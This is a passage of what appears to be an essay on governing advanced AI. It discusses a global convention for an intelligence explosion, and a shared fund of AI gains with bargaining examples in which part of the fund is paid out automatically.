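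MacAskill's wish to avoid locking in major decisions supports the same conclusion. Forethought also proposes a global convention to govern the *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI would rapidly improve AI, and considers the convention worth having even without a joint project. If governments agreed on its membership and voting rules in advance, a country that pulled ahead later could not make a veto a condition of attending, though it could still stay away.

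Holding the gains in common gives the leader a reason to negotiate, but nobody benefits from the money while the parties argue. The wait hurts the poorest most, and in the version of the example that accounts for this, the third party got only about 25 units. An agreement could reduce this problem by paying out part of the fund automatically. If each party received 10 of the 90 units at once and the other 60 stayed in the fund, the same bargaining method would give roughly 38, 32 and 30. The immediate payment lets the smaller parties hold out for a fairer share of the rest.

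Somebody still has to create the fund, and an existing leader could refuse to join. Having AI systems enforce the agreement might stop the leader from backing out later, but would not persuade it to sign. If the leader is a company, its home government could set up the fund through taxation without the company's consent. Whether people in other countries received any of the money would then depend on that government and on whoever in its legislature could block payments abroad.
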